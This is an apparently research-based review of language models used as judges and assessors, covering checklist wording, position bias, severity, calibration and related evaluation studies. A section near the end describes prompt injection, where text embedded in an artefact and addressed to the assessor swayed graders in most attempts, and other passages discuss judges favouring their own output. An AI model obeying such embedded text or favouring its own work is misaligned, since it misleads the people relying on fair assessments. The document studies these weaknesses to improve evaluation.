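A model can get much better at noticing incomplete answers if it first lists what a complete one would contain. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with 200 ambiguous questions, each with several correct answers. For each question, the model was given a reference text and an answer, and had to say whether the answer was complete. The answer was either a copy of the reference text or covered only half of its points.

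In one version of the test, the judge split the answer into separate claims and checked each against the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 55.5 percent of the half answers as incomplete, and GPT-4.1 recognised 16 percent. Every claim in a half answer can be true, so this check can miss what the answer leaves out. In another version, the judge split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 then recognised 95 percent of the half answers, and GPT-4.1 recognised 87 percent. In a smaller test, just mentioning completeness in the instructions did not have this effect.

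The same procedure would suit item 15. The model would list every solution the article tested and then look for the class sizes of each.

The thorough procedure isn't always the right one, though. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand, and accepted nine that the test counted as incomplete, because what they did include was correct. By that standard, the thorough procedure did worst. Whether a partial answer is good enough depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and if the criterion doesn't specify this, the model could apply either standard.

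### Vague, compound and conditional wording

Raters using item 6 of GRoLTS check whether the article includes "information about the distribution of the observed variables", which can be read in two ways. The language models often accepted basic descriptive statistics, while the experts wanted evidence that the researchers had checked their statistical assumptions.

Vagueness has a fairly small effect on accuracy in the largest comparison of criterion types. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges on 3,486 decisions about whether a chatbot's response met one requirement of the user's instructions, and reported accuracy by criterion type for four of them. On loosely defined criteria, such as whether a response completed its task, these models usually scored a few points below their own averages. The largest gap was nine points, for o3-mini.

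A compound criterion combines two requirements but allows only one answer. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example that a response should identify George Washington as the first American president and mention that he served two terms. A response may do only one of these, so the paper recommends two separate criteria.

According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model answering a compound question often concentrates on whichever part stands out most in the prompt. The researchers replaced the question of whether a programming task had gone correctly with three narrower ones, about the requirements, the output format and signs of errors. Each question alone gave an accuracy of 75.2 to 76.4 percent, and all three together gave 78.3 percent. Some of this modest gain may come from averaging three scores, which evens out random errors.

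Conditional criteria raise a different problem. If a study's goal is to classify people, item 16 of GRoLTS asks whether the article reports entropy (a measure of how clearly people fall into separate classes). When the study has another goal, neither yes nor no is obviously right, and the checklist has no third answer. In RuVerBench, GPT-5.4 often treated a conditional criterion as a requirement even when its condition wasn't met. But Pan and colleagues found that all four models were about as accurate on conditional criteria as on the rest, so conditions don't always lead to errors. They may matter less when it is obvious whether the condition applies.

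### What rewriting the checklist achieved

Van der Kuil and colleagues used the disagreements between models and experts to find the items that needed rewriting. They followed four rules:

- Replace vague terms with things that a reader can observe in the article.
- Split questions that ask about more than one thing.
- Remove "if" questions that require the reader to infer whether they apply.
- Ask only for information that an article can reasonably be expected to state.

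Eight experts discussed the proposed changes, and the new checklist had 19 items. The researchers split item 15 into two questions, one about the final solution and one about all the solutions tested. They added examples to item 6, such as tests for normality, and deleted item 18 and three others. They didn't apply their rules everywhere. One new item still begins with "if", and another still asks for both a mean and a variance.

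The models then applied the new checklist to the same 38 PTSD studies. The table shows how well they agreed with the experts on individual items (Cohen's kappa) and on how the studies ranked from best to worst reported (rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

| Model | Kappa, old checklist | Kappa, new checklist | Rank correlation, old | Rank correlation, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
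| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Magistral Small | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Kappa rose for every model with the new checklist, from 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73. The researchers also tried the checklist on 32 studies of educational achievement and 37 of adolescent delinquency. Across all three topics, kappa was between 0.41 and 0.73.

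Some of this gain comes from deleting the worst items, not from clearer wording. Deleting them raises the average even if the models answer every other question as before. For example, if a model were right 70 percent of the time across the 21 items, dropping an item it got right 10 percent of the time would raise its average to 73 percent. The paper doesn't give the old kappa without the four deleted items, which would show how much the deletions contributed.

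Another difficulty is that the experts had rated the PTSD studies with the old checklist, and the researchers carried those answers over to the new items where they could. This works for the new question about all the solutions tested, which is a clearer wording of the old item 15, but not for the new question about the final solution, because an expert who answered no to the old item may have seen class sizes for the final solution or none at all. The new checklist also asks whether the article reports entropy, while the old answers were to a conditional question. Entropy was one of three items on which the PTSD results differed from those for the other two topics, and van der Kuil and colleagues suggest that the carried-over answers may be the reason.

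They also revised the checklist after studying the models' errors on the same 38 studies, so the new wording could have been tailored to those studies. Kappa was about as high on the other two topics, which makes this less of a concern, but nobody had the models apply the old checklist to those topics, so the results there can't show an improvement. The rewriting probably did help, because all five models improved and the changes address errors visible in their rationales. Experts would have to answer the new questions afresh to show how much it helped.

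### Better answers, worse ranking

GPT-5 mini had the highest kappa on the new PTSD checklist but the lowest rank correlation. On the old checklist, its rank correlation had been the highest. Rank correlation matters to anyone who uses total scores to decide which studies to read first or give more weight.

A model can get more items wrong than another and still rank the studies more accurately, because a ranking depends on where the errors fall. If one model wrongly answers yes to the same three items for every study, it is wrong on three of 19 items each time, but every total rises by three and the order stays the same. Another model might make only one error per study and still reverse the order of two studies with close totals. If it gives one point too many to a study that deserves 11 and one too few to a study that deserves 12, the first scores 12 and the second 11.

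The paper doesn't report whether this happened to GPT-5 mini. Chance may also have contributed, since with 38 studies the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.41 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.65. Even so, a high kappa doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

When Van der Kuil and colleagues recalculated the rankings using only the items on which models and experts agreed most, the correlations rose to between 0.58 and 0.93. They suggest that models could answer these items while people handle the rest. The correlations are high partly because the items were selected for agreement, and two assessors who give nearly the same answers will arrive at similar totals. Rankings that omit the difficult items also no longer reflect what those items were meant to measure.

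### One criterion at a time or all together

An assessor can give a model the whole checklist at once or ask about each criterion separately. Asking separately takes more computation, because the model has to process the artefact again for every criterion, but Pan and colleagues found that it was more accurate. When the models wrote a rationale before each verdict, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 82.2 when judging criteria separately and 70.4 when judging them together. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4 and 69.9.

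Their test favours separate judging, however, because it consists of criteria that had caused trouble in joint judging and takes many of its reference judgements from separate judging. To build it, they had four models judge whole checklists and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The models then judged each of these criteria alone. If all four now agreed, their answer became the reference judgement for the easier part of the test. The gap between joint and separate judging is therefore probably smaller on an ordinary checklist.

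RuVerBench doesn't have this problem, because people supplied its labels. Peng and colleagues used a fifth of its items to test six models on judging criteria one at a time and in small groups. On the research reports, grouping changed the scores by -6.5 to +2.3 points. On the programming records, every model lost accuracy when it judged four or five criteria together. With five, Kimi K2.6 lost 19.7 points and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4. The programming records were about seven times as long as the reports, and the evidence for a single criterion was often scattered through them.

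The size of these losses is uncertain. A fifth of the programming items is about 169, and only around 29 of those would be unmet criteria if the proportions matched the full set. The score averages four categories, so one extra mistake on an unmet criterion in a small category can lower the score by several points. If GLM-5.1 started near its usual 80.8, a loss of 35 points would leave it no better than guessing, which is hard to explain by divided attention alone. The researchers replaced unreadable answers with random ones, so formatting errors in the longer replies may have contributed to the losses.

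Other criteria on the list can also change a verdict. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers at Peking University and Tencent call this rubric interference, "rubric" being their word for a criterion. They tested for it in four ways:

- They compared the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict on the same criterion in the full list.
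- They compared a short list with a longer one that contained it.
- They shuffled the order of the criteria.
- They added criteria from unrelated conversations.

The models were small open ones, the largest being Qwen3-32B. That model judged medical conversations on up to ten criteria each, applying the criteria both one at a time and all together. All the verdicts matched in only 36 percent of conversations, although about 89 percent of individual verdicts stayed the same. The first figure is lower because one changed verdict makes the whole conversation a mismatch. If each of ten verdicts has an 89 percent chance of staying the same, all ten will do so only about 30 percent of the time. The changes weren't random noise, since the models agreed with themselves at least 98 percent of the time when a test was repeated unchanged.

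When a model judges several criteria together, its verdict on one can depend on the others, which makes it inconsistent but not necessarily less accurate. The researchers compared single and joint verdicts with those of GPT-4.1. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 83.0 percent of criteria when judging them singly and 81.5 percent when judging them jointly. Qwen3-8B agreed more often when judging jointly, on 77.3 percent of criteria compared with 72.9 percent. GPT-4.1 can also be wrong, so these figures are only a rough guide to accuracy.

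Neighbouring criteria can distract a model, but they can also clarify what a criterion means, as items 17 and 18 of GRoLTS do for a human reader. A sensible compromise may be to show the model the whole checklist for reference and ask for a verdict on one item at a time, though none of these tests included that approach.

### Requiring evidence for each score

Another way to keep a model to the criteria is to demand evidence for each judgement. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a system called RULERS for scoring texts such as student essays. It works in three stages:

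1. A model turns the scoring guide into a fixed checklist, with rules for what counts as evidence. The same checklist then applies to every text.
2. The model marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A program checks that the evidence follows the rules, for example that a quotation really occurs in the text.
3. A statistical formula converts the marks into a score on the human scale, using 200 texts that people have already scored.

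The models tested were from the GPT-4o generation, which is now old. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores (weighted kappa) was 0.44 when it read the guide and gave a score, and 0.71 with RULERS. The adjustment to human scores explains only part of this gain. When Hong and colleagues added only this adjustment to simple scoring by GPT-4o mini, kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.54, while the full system reached 0.71 with the same model.

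The evidence requirement itself contributed little to accuracy. Without it, kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.68 on the essays and by 0.02 to 0.05 on three other sets of texts. Each drop is within the margin of error, although kappa fell on all four sets. The requirement's main benefit is that a person can check a score against the evidence given for it.

Requiring a quotation can't solve the problem with item 15 either. Van der Kuil and colleagues required their models to quote the article, and the models still answered yes too often. A genuine quotation shows that the article reports one set of class sizes, but not that it reports all of them. To show that, the model would have to supply a quotation for each solution. The "partly present" mark in RULERS would also have helped, because the model could have used it when an article reported only some of the class sizes.

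RULERS cannot correct a poorly written criterion. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that if the original scoring guide is vague, the fixed checklist made from it may be vague too. The model will then apply one reading consistently, even if the guide's writers meant something else.

### Does a clearer criterion still measure the same thing?

Changing a method until a model can apply it may change what the method measures, and some of the GRoLTS revisions did this. Two of the deleted items covered why data were missing and which variables were related to people dropping out. Both matter in a study that follows people for years, but a study can now get full marks without reporting either. Deleting item 18 also made the checklist easier to pass, because very few studies had met it. The new entropy question applies to every study, so one that never set out to classify people loses a point for not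 reporting entropy.

People often argue that unclear criteria cause trouble for people too, so a clearer checklist is better for everyone. One study by Minozzi and colleagues gives this some support, because its raters agreed much better on RoB 2 once they had written down how to apply it. Van der Kuil and colleagues also expect their revision to help human raters, but they didn't compare how often people agreed when using each version.

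This reply justifies clarifying an item, but not deleting it. If experts can agree on whether an article explains its missing data but a model can't judge this reliably, it makes sense to leave that item to the experts. Minozzi and colleagues' raters kept RoB 2 unchanged and added notes on how to interpret it. A model could receive the same notes.

Splitting an item is safer than deleting it, provided that the parts together mean the same as the original. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model divide a criterion into parts that are each necessary and together cover its full meaning. The original criterion can stay above its parts, so that an artefact meets it only if it meets all of them. Item 14 of GRoLTS, for example, covered whether the article reports how many solutions the researchers tried, including one with a single class. The new checklist has separate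 questions for the number and the single-class solution. Two yes answers are equivalent to a yes on the old item, so researchers can still compare new ratings of that item with old ones.

Reviewers could split the findings in an architecture review in the same way. A model could judge from the design documents whether a decision might harm some quality of the system, and the stakeholders could say whether the system needs that quality.

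## What systematic errors do models make as assessors?

A model may understand a criterion and still apply it too harshly, or favour whichever of two designs it reads first. These errors go in one direction, so they add up over many findings, whereas random errors partly cancel out. Repeating the evaluation doesn't necessarily reveal them, because the model may make the same error each time.

### A judge can be consistent and wrong

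Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as LLM judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. For each item, the judge compared two answers to the same prompt and chose the better one. The items came from three public test sets:

- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons, labelled by people according to which answer they preferred. They could also call a tie.
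- JudgeBench has 350 comparisons, labelled by which answer is objectively correct.
- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one answer that people had chosen and one that they had rejected.

Most of the judges also evaluated the first two sets several times, with each pair shown in both orders. The table shows results for six of these judges on JudgeBench. Repeat agreement is corrected for chance, like kappa, and 1 means perfect agreement.

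| Judge and release date | Repeat agreement | Verdicts that changed with the order | Kappa with the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 0.896 | 38.0% | 0.325 |
| Qwen 3 8B, April 2025 | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 0.915 | 21.9% | 0.578 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
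| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 0.606 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge but one of the least accurate. It gave nearly the same verdicts every time, but swapping the order of the two answers changed more than a third of them. When a verdict changes with the order, at most one of the two versions can be right, so with the answers in random order, this alone would limit the judge to about 82 percent accuracy. It agreed with the labels on 64.5 percent of items, so it must also have made many errors that neither repeating the test nor swapping the order would reveal.

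The order of the answers probably matters most when a model can't tell which answer is better. For the typical judge, the share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9 percent on MT-Bench to 17 percent on the harder JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, were slightly less affected by order there than on MT-Bench.

Newer models often show less position bias, but not always. Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built for step-by-step reasoning would show little of it, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. However, they switched off or restricted the models' reasoning to make the judges comparable, so the other two, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, might do better in normal use.

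The paper's separate score for position bias may not match its stated definition. Norman and colleagues define it as the distance between one half and the first position's share of wins, and Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192 on MT-Bench. But swapping the order of the answers changed only 18.9 percent of its verdicts there, which, leaving ties aside, can move the first position's share at most 9.5 points from one half. The published score looks more like the gap between the two positions' shares, so the percentage of changed verdicts is the safer figure.

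An architect who asks a model to compare two designs could get an answer that depends on which design comes first. If the model picks the microservices version only when that version comes first, its choice reflects the order rather than the designs. Averaging the results from both orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it doesn't make the model any better at telling the designs apart.

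Norman and colleagues also warn against relying on percentage agreement. The best judges agreed with people on about 85 percent of MT-Bench comparisons, but no judge had a kappa above 0.511. Chance agreement, the researchers' explanation for the gap, can't account for all of it, because 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78 if "first", "second" and "tie" were equally common. The rest probably comes from ties, since the 85 percent excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. The judges may therefore be much worse at recognising that two answers are equally good than at choosing between unequal ones.

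A model that judges well on one test set may not do so on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three sets. The rankings differed partly because the MT-Bench scores were so close that a small difference could move a judge several places.

Norman and colleagues recommend these checks before anyone relies on an LLM judge:

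1. Report a measure that corrects for chance.
2. Show each pair in both orders.
3. Repeat the test at least three times.
4. Use at least two test sets, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeat agreement is above 0.95, make sure that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) disputes the common assumption that reliability is the main limit on a judge's quality. A judge could pass the order and repetition checks by ignoring what it was supposed to assess. Such a judge could also match many published labels, since scoring rules that ignored the quality in question reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public test sets.

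### Severity and leniency

Pairwise comparisons can't show whether a model is too harsh a judge, because a harsh judge and a generous one may choose the same winner every time. Severity matters when the model scores each artefact or decides whether it passes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored answers to legal questions on a five-point scale. A legal expert, helped by two students, scored 323 of the same answers without seeing the model's scores. GPT-5.4 was stricter by 0.53 points on average. The difference was mostly in the middle of the scale. When GPT-5.4 gave a 1 or a 5, the human team gave the same score about 90 percent of the time.

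Other models grade too generously. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal exams, describes a Polish study in which a model graded three legal judgments written by AI. Although the model had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three because of fundamental errors.

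A likely cause is that a scale rarely defines how good a "four" has to be, so the model applies its own standard. That standard can change without warning. Nagl cites a study by Sunkavalli in which updates to a model shifted its severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. As a share of the scale, that is about as large as GPT-5.4's entire bias in the Colombian test.

Human examiners also vary in severity. In a study of German law exams that Nagl reviews, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. A model may well be no more severe or lenient than an individual examiner, but if one model grades every script, there are no other examiners to offset its bias.

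Measures of agreement can miss whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient. Nagl points out that a judge's scores could correlate perfectly with the examiners' even if the judge gave every script three points too many. This would not affect the ranking, but it would let some failing students pass. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore recommends reporting, for each line of a checklist, how often the judge accepts something it should reject and how often it rejects something it should accept.

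A severe assessor gives too many trials a "high" rating in a risk-of-bias appraisal, as ChatGPT-o3 did. In an architecture review, severity may partly explain the long lists of minor risks. If a model also rates nearly every scenario as important and difficult, the ratings no longer help the team decide what to analyse first.

### Which errors can be corrected?

A constant bias is fairly easy to correct. If a model scores every artefact one point too high, an evaluator can compare some of its scores with human scores, calculate the average difference and subtract it from the model's other scores, without knowing anything about the individual artefacts.

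*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such a correction can go. The researchers divided interviews with eight mathematics teachers into 712 excerpts. Five models each wrote one sentence per excerpt on what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, judged all the sentences. Four trained people rated a sample of 60, with three of them rating each sentence.

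The judge's average score was higher than the people's for all five models, so its average error of 0.91 on the five-point scale was also the average amount by which it overscored. The last two columns of the table show the effect of subtracting 0.91 from each of the judge's scores.

| Model that wrote the sentences | People's score | Judge's score | Corrected score | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
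| GPT-5.1 | 4.05 | 4.82 | 3.91 | −0.13 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.94 | 4.94 | 4.03 | +0.08 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.78 | 4.92 | 4.01 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.58 | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.35 |
| Command R+ | 3.48 | 4.54 | 3.63 | +0.15 |

The correction reduces the average error from 0.91 to 0.19. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the correction was derived from the same scores it corrects. The people and the judge also used different criteria, so leniency may not explain all of the difference between their scores.

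Subtracting the same number from every score can't change the ranking. The people ranked GPT-5.1 first, while the judge ranked it third both before and after the correction. The rank correlation was 0.60, which could easily be due to chance with only five models. Han and colleagues recommend using such a judge to rule out the weakest models, because the judge and the people had the same two models at the bottom. But two random rankings of five models would have the same bottom two one time in ten.

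Subtracting 0.91 from the judge's scores can make the scores for individual sentences less accurate. In one excerpt, someone says, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot," and a model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People gave the model's sentence 4.89, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker didn't explicitly say they were astonished. The correction would move the judge's score even further from the people's. In another excerpt, the speaker says little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. People gave this sentence 2.22 and the judge gave it 5, which would still be far too high after the correction.

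In these examples, the judge rewarded sentences that stayed close to the speaker's literal words, whether or not they captured the meaning. Nobody can correct such errors from the scores alone. If two sentences both score 5 but one deserves a 2, any rule that uses only the score must treat them alike, so someone has to read the sentences to find the wrong score. Han and colleagues picked these examples for their large disagreements, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

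The Colombian test falls between these two cases. Adding half a point to every score would distort the reliable scores at the ends of the scale, but a conversion table could raise only the middle ones. This works because the size of the error depends on the score, which the evaluator can see.

Errors that depend on some other visible feature, such as the order of two answers, can also be reduced without judging the content again. The severe RoB 2 ratings are harder to correct, because changing all of ChatGPT-o3's "high" ratings to "some concerns" would also remove the few that the expert panel shared. The Polish result could be either kind of error. It covers only three texts, all of them bad, so we can't tell whether the judge overrates every text or missed the fatal mistakes in these.

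### Longer answers

Earlier studies often found that judges preferred longer answers, but Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this. For all 21 judges they tested, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They suggest the problem has become much smaller over the last two generations of models, but warn that they tested only one kind of comparison with one set of instructions.

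A near-zero correlation between answer length and a judge's scores doesn't prove that length has no influence. If the shorter answers in a test happen to be better, their quality may raise their scores enough to cancel out the judge's bias toward longer answers.

Length may still affect scores when an LLM judges whole reports. Kakran and colleagues found that their LLM judge rated Claude's long SAAM reports higher than people did. They suspected that length contributed to this, but didn't test it by shortening the reports.

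Models' preference for longer texts may arise because such texts contain more material that could satisfy a criterion. Models may also have learned the preference from people, since Nagl reports that human examiners give longer legal answers higher grades. In a structured evaluation, a wordy architecture document could score well for completeness even if it left out the important decisions.

### Preference for the model's own output

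Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own output over other work. It does most harm when the model's work is worse than the alternative, which can still happen with the strongest public models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model that favoured its own work over an employee's on such tasks would often choose the weaker version.

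These tasks are closer to professional evaluation than most test questions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round that included graphic design and planning research projects, for which models had to gather context and use tools. Epoch itself judged whether the results were good enough, using the same standards as for human work.

A model may prefer its own output for reasons other than recognising and favouring itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses several. The output may be better, although earlier studies still found a preference after accounting for quality. The model may also prefer text that seems familiar, or consider a certain style good and write in that style itself.

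A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a simpler explanation in a discussion of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. To judge an answer, a model has to work out its own, at least implicitly. If it repeats the mistake it made when it first answered the question, it will approve that earlier answer. Nagl cites evidence that fits this explanation. Without a reference answer, judges agreed with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves.

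Self-preference bias is hard to measure because researchers have to separate it from real differences in quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing responses of nearly equal quality. Researchers can also replace the judge's own wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge approves both equally often, it is probably bad at the question rather than biased towards itself.

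A judge may favor text from other models made by the same company, so using a different model as the judge may not prevent bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines this preference and cites a study that found it even when judges scored answers against fixed criteria. The paper also tests whether the preference shrinks after accounting for how likely the judge would have been to write the text.

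Self-preference doesn't always affect the outcome. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge in the study by Kakran and colleagues, scored its own SAAM reports lower for relevance than Claude's. In the Colombian study, GPT-5.4 judged a group of models that included itself, and its ranking still agreed with the human ranking.

The risk that a model will favour its own judgement is clearest when it has to choose between that judgement and someone else's. Claude Opus 4.5 faced this choice in the review of vagus nerve stimulation, where it reconciled its own ratings with those of three other systems. If an architect asked a model to merge its own list of risks with the team's, the model might drop the team's findings even when they were better.

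### Wording and labels

Changing the instructions can change a model's verdicts, although it made little difference in the risk-of-bias test with Claude 2. Nagl describes a study of German law exams in which a grading scheme and a sample solution improved GPT-5's agreement with human graders but reduced GPT-5.1's. An organisation that switches models therefore can't assume that its tested prompt will work as well as before.

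Information about a text's author can also influence a judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labeling a text as the judge's own or another model's could bias the verdict in either direction. In an architecture review, it would therefore be sensible to remove vendor and author names that the evaluation doesn't need.

### Different answers on repeated runs

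Language models choose each word from several likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model judges repeated more than 95 percent of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70 percent at temperature 1. Even at 0, verdicts can differ between runs, which engineers usually attribute to rounding differences in the computation.

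Norman and colleagues used temperature 0 throughout and found average repeat agreement of 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench. Newer models were not always more repeatable. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.868, slightly below the much older GPT-4o mini.

When a method combines many judgements, changing one can change the overall result. RoB 2, for example, combines ratings from five domains. If a model has a 95 percent chance of repeating its rating in each domain, and the changes are independent, it will repeat all five only 77 percent of the time.

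Averaging several runs reduces this random variation but doesn't remove a constant bias. It also can't fix a flawed scoring guide, which Nagl notes may cause the same error in every script. Nagl recommends grading a sample several times, with different versions of the guide and with two judges, to identify the sources of variation. Repeating the test on a single day can make a model look more stable than it is, because companies sometimes update their models without announcing it.

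### Invented and misread evidence

Nagl separates three questions about a quotation that a judge gives as evidence: whether the passage exists, whether it means what the judge says, and whether it justifies the score. Invented evidence fails on the first question. A computer can easily check that question when the passage should be in the artefact, but it can't easily check the other two.

Models sometimes invent details, as one did when copying information from architecture papers for Kakran and colleagues. The problem can be much larger when a model cites outside sources from memory. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, only 53.2 percent of the legal provisions that models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or didn't exist. The figure is only a rough guide, because the models were answering legal questions rather than assessing anything, and GPT-5.4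 classified the citations. But an assessor that relies on memory for a database's limits or the wording of a standard could make the same kind of mistake.

Misread evidence is harder to notice because the quotation is real. For instance, a student may state a legal rule only to reject it, and a judge may give credit for the rule anyway. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes such a case in a team of AI agents. The judge looked for statements that contradicted the facts, and it counted a teammate's error against the agent that reported it.

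Three more capable judge models reproduced the problem when the researchers scored their verdicts in the same way, because the judge's question didn't match what the study was meant to measure. The mistake also distorts comparisons between systems, because a system whose agents report more of each other's errors will look less truthful than one whose agents ignore them.

The same could happen in the review of the online shop. Suppose the team writes, "The architect assumed that the database could carry 2,000 transactions per second, but the load test showed 1,200." A judge checking the report for false statements might object to the figure of 2,000, although the team mentioned it only to correct it. Careful reports often repeat mistaken claims to correct them, so they would be particularly likely to lose points.

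### Text that sways the assessor

A model reads both its instructions and the artefact as text, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. Someone who wants a good result can exploit this by adding text addressed to the assessor to the artefact. Nagl cites a study in which models graded answers against criteria, and embedded instructions succeeded in 56.9 percent of attempts on average.

Nagl does not consider any judge of this kind robust against manipulation yet. The risk depends partly on who supplies the artefact. Researchers who publish trials have usually had no reason to write for an AI assessor, but a vendor whose contract depends on an architecture review has one. A judge's good record on artefacts written in good faith is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle one written to influence it.

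## Does a model's stated confidence show when it is wrong?

In most tests, a model's stated confidence is only slightly lower when it is wrong. LLM judges, including several released in 2026, are also usually right less often than their confidence implies. An architect who receives 47 findings from a model would save a lot of time by checking only the ones it is least confident about, but could miss errors it stated confidently.

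### Three sources of confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to have it state a number, for example from 0 to 100, along with its judgement. Any model can do this, and the number can in principle reflect anything in the artefact, such as a missing page. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, so the number may not match how often the model is right.

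The second source is the probability that the model assigns to each permitted answer. If a model gives "high" 52 percent and "some concerns" 45 percent, it nearly chose a different rating, which the rating alone would not show. But a model that misreads a criterion may assign nearly 100 percent to the wrong answer, so this probability can't expose a misunderstanding. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability may mainly reflect how well the answer fits that reasoning, even if the reasoning is unsound.

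Outsiders often can't get these probabilities either. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.4 only in some configurations.

The third source of confidence is agreement between repeated runs. If seven of ten runs rate a trial "high", the confidence is 70 percent. This exposes judgements that change from run to run, but not errors that the model repeats. If a model misreads item 15 of the GRoLTS checklist the same way in all ten runs, its confidence will be 100 percent.

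A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly on another, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, so researchers have to specify which one they used.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its judgements that prove correct. In an invented example, a model makes 100 findings about several online shops and states a confidence of either 90 or 60 percent for each. Architects who know the systems check every finding.

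| Stated confidence | Findings | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The model is overconfident in both groups. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

(60/100) × 15 + (40/100) × 5 = 9 + 2 = 11 percentage points

Real confidence values vary more, so researchers first sort them into groups. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), for example, uses ten groups of equal width. The result depends partly on the grouping, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out.

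The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct finding and 0 for a wrong one. A correct finding at 90 percent confidence adds only 0.01, while a wrong one adds 0.81. For the 100 findings:

(45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 22 × 0.16 + 18 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.226

Lower is better. Saying "50 percent" every time would score 0.25, so this model does only slightly better than that.

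### Good calibration can be useless

Of the 100 findings, 67 were correct. If the model had stated 67 percent confidence for every finding, its calibration error would have been zero, but the architect could not have used those figures to decide which findings to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to measure separately whether a model states higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones.

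The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct finding has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in the example scores 0.61, and a model that assigns 67 percent confidence to every finding scores 0.5.

The Brier score, where lower is better, combines calibration and ranking. A constant confidence of 67 percent would score 0.221, slightly better than the model's 0.226, even though it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model's stated confidence levels had been 75 and 55 percent instead of 90 and 60, it would have scored 0.212 with the same ranking.

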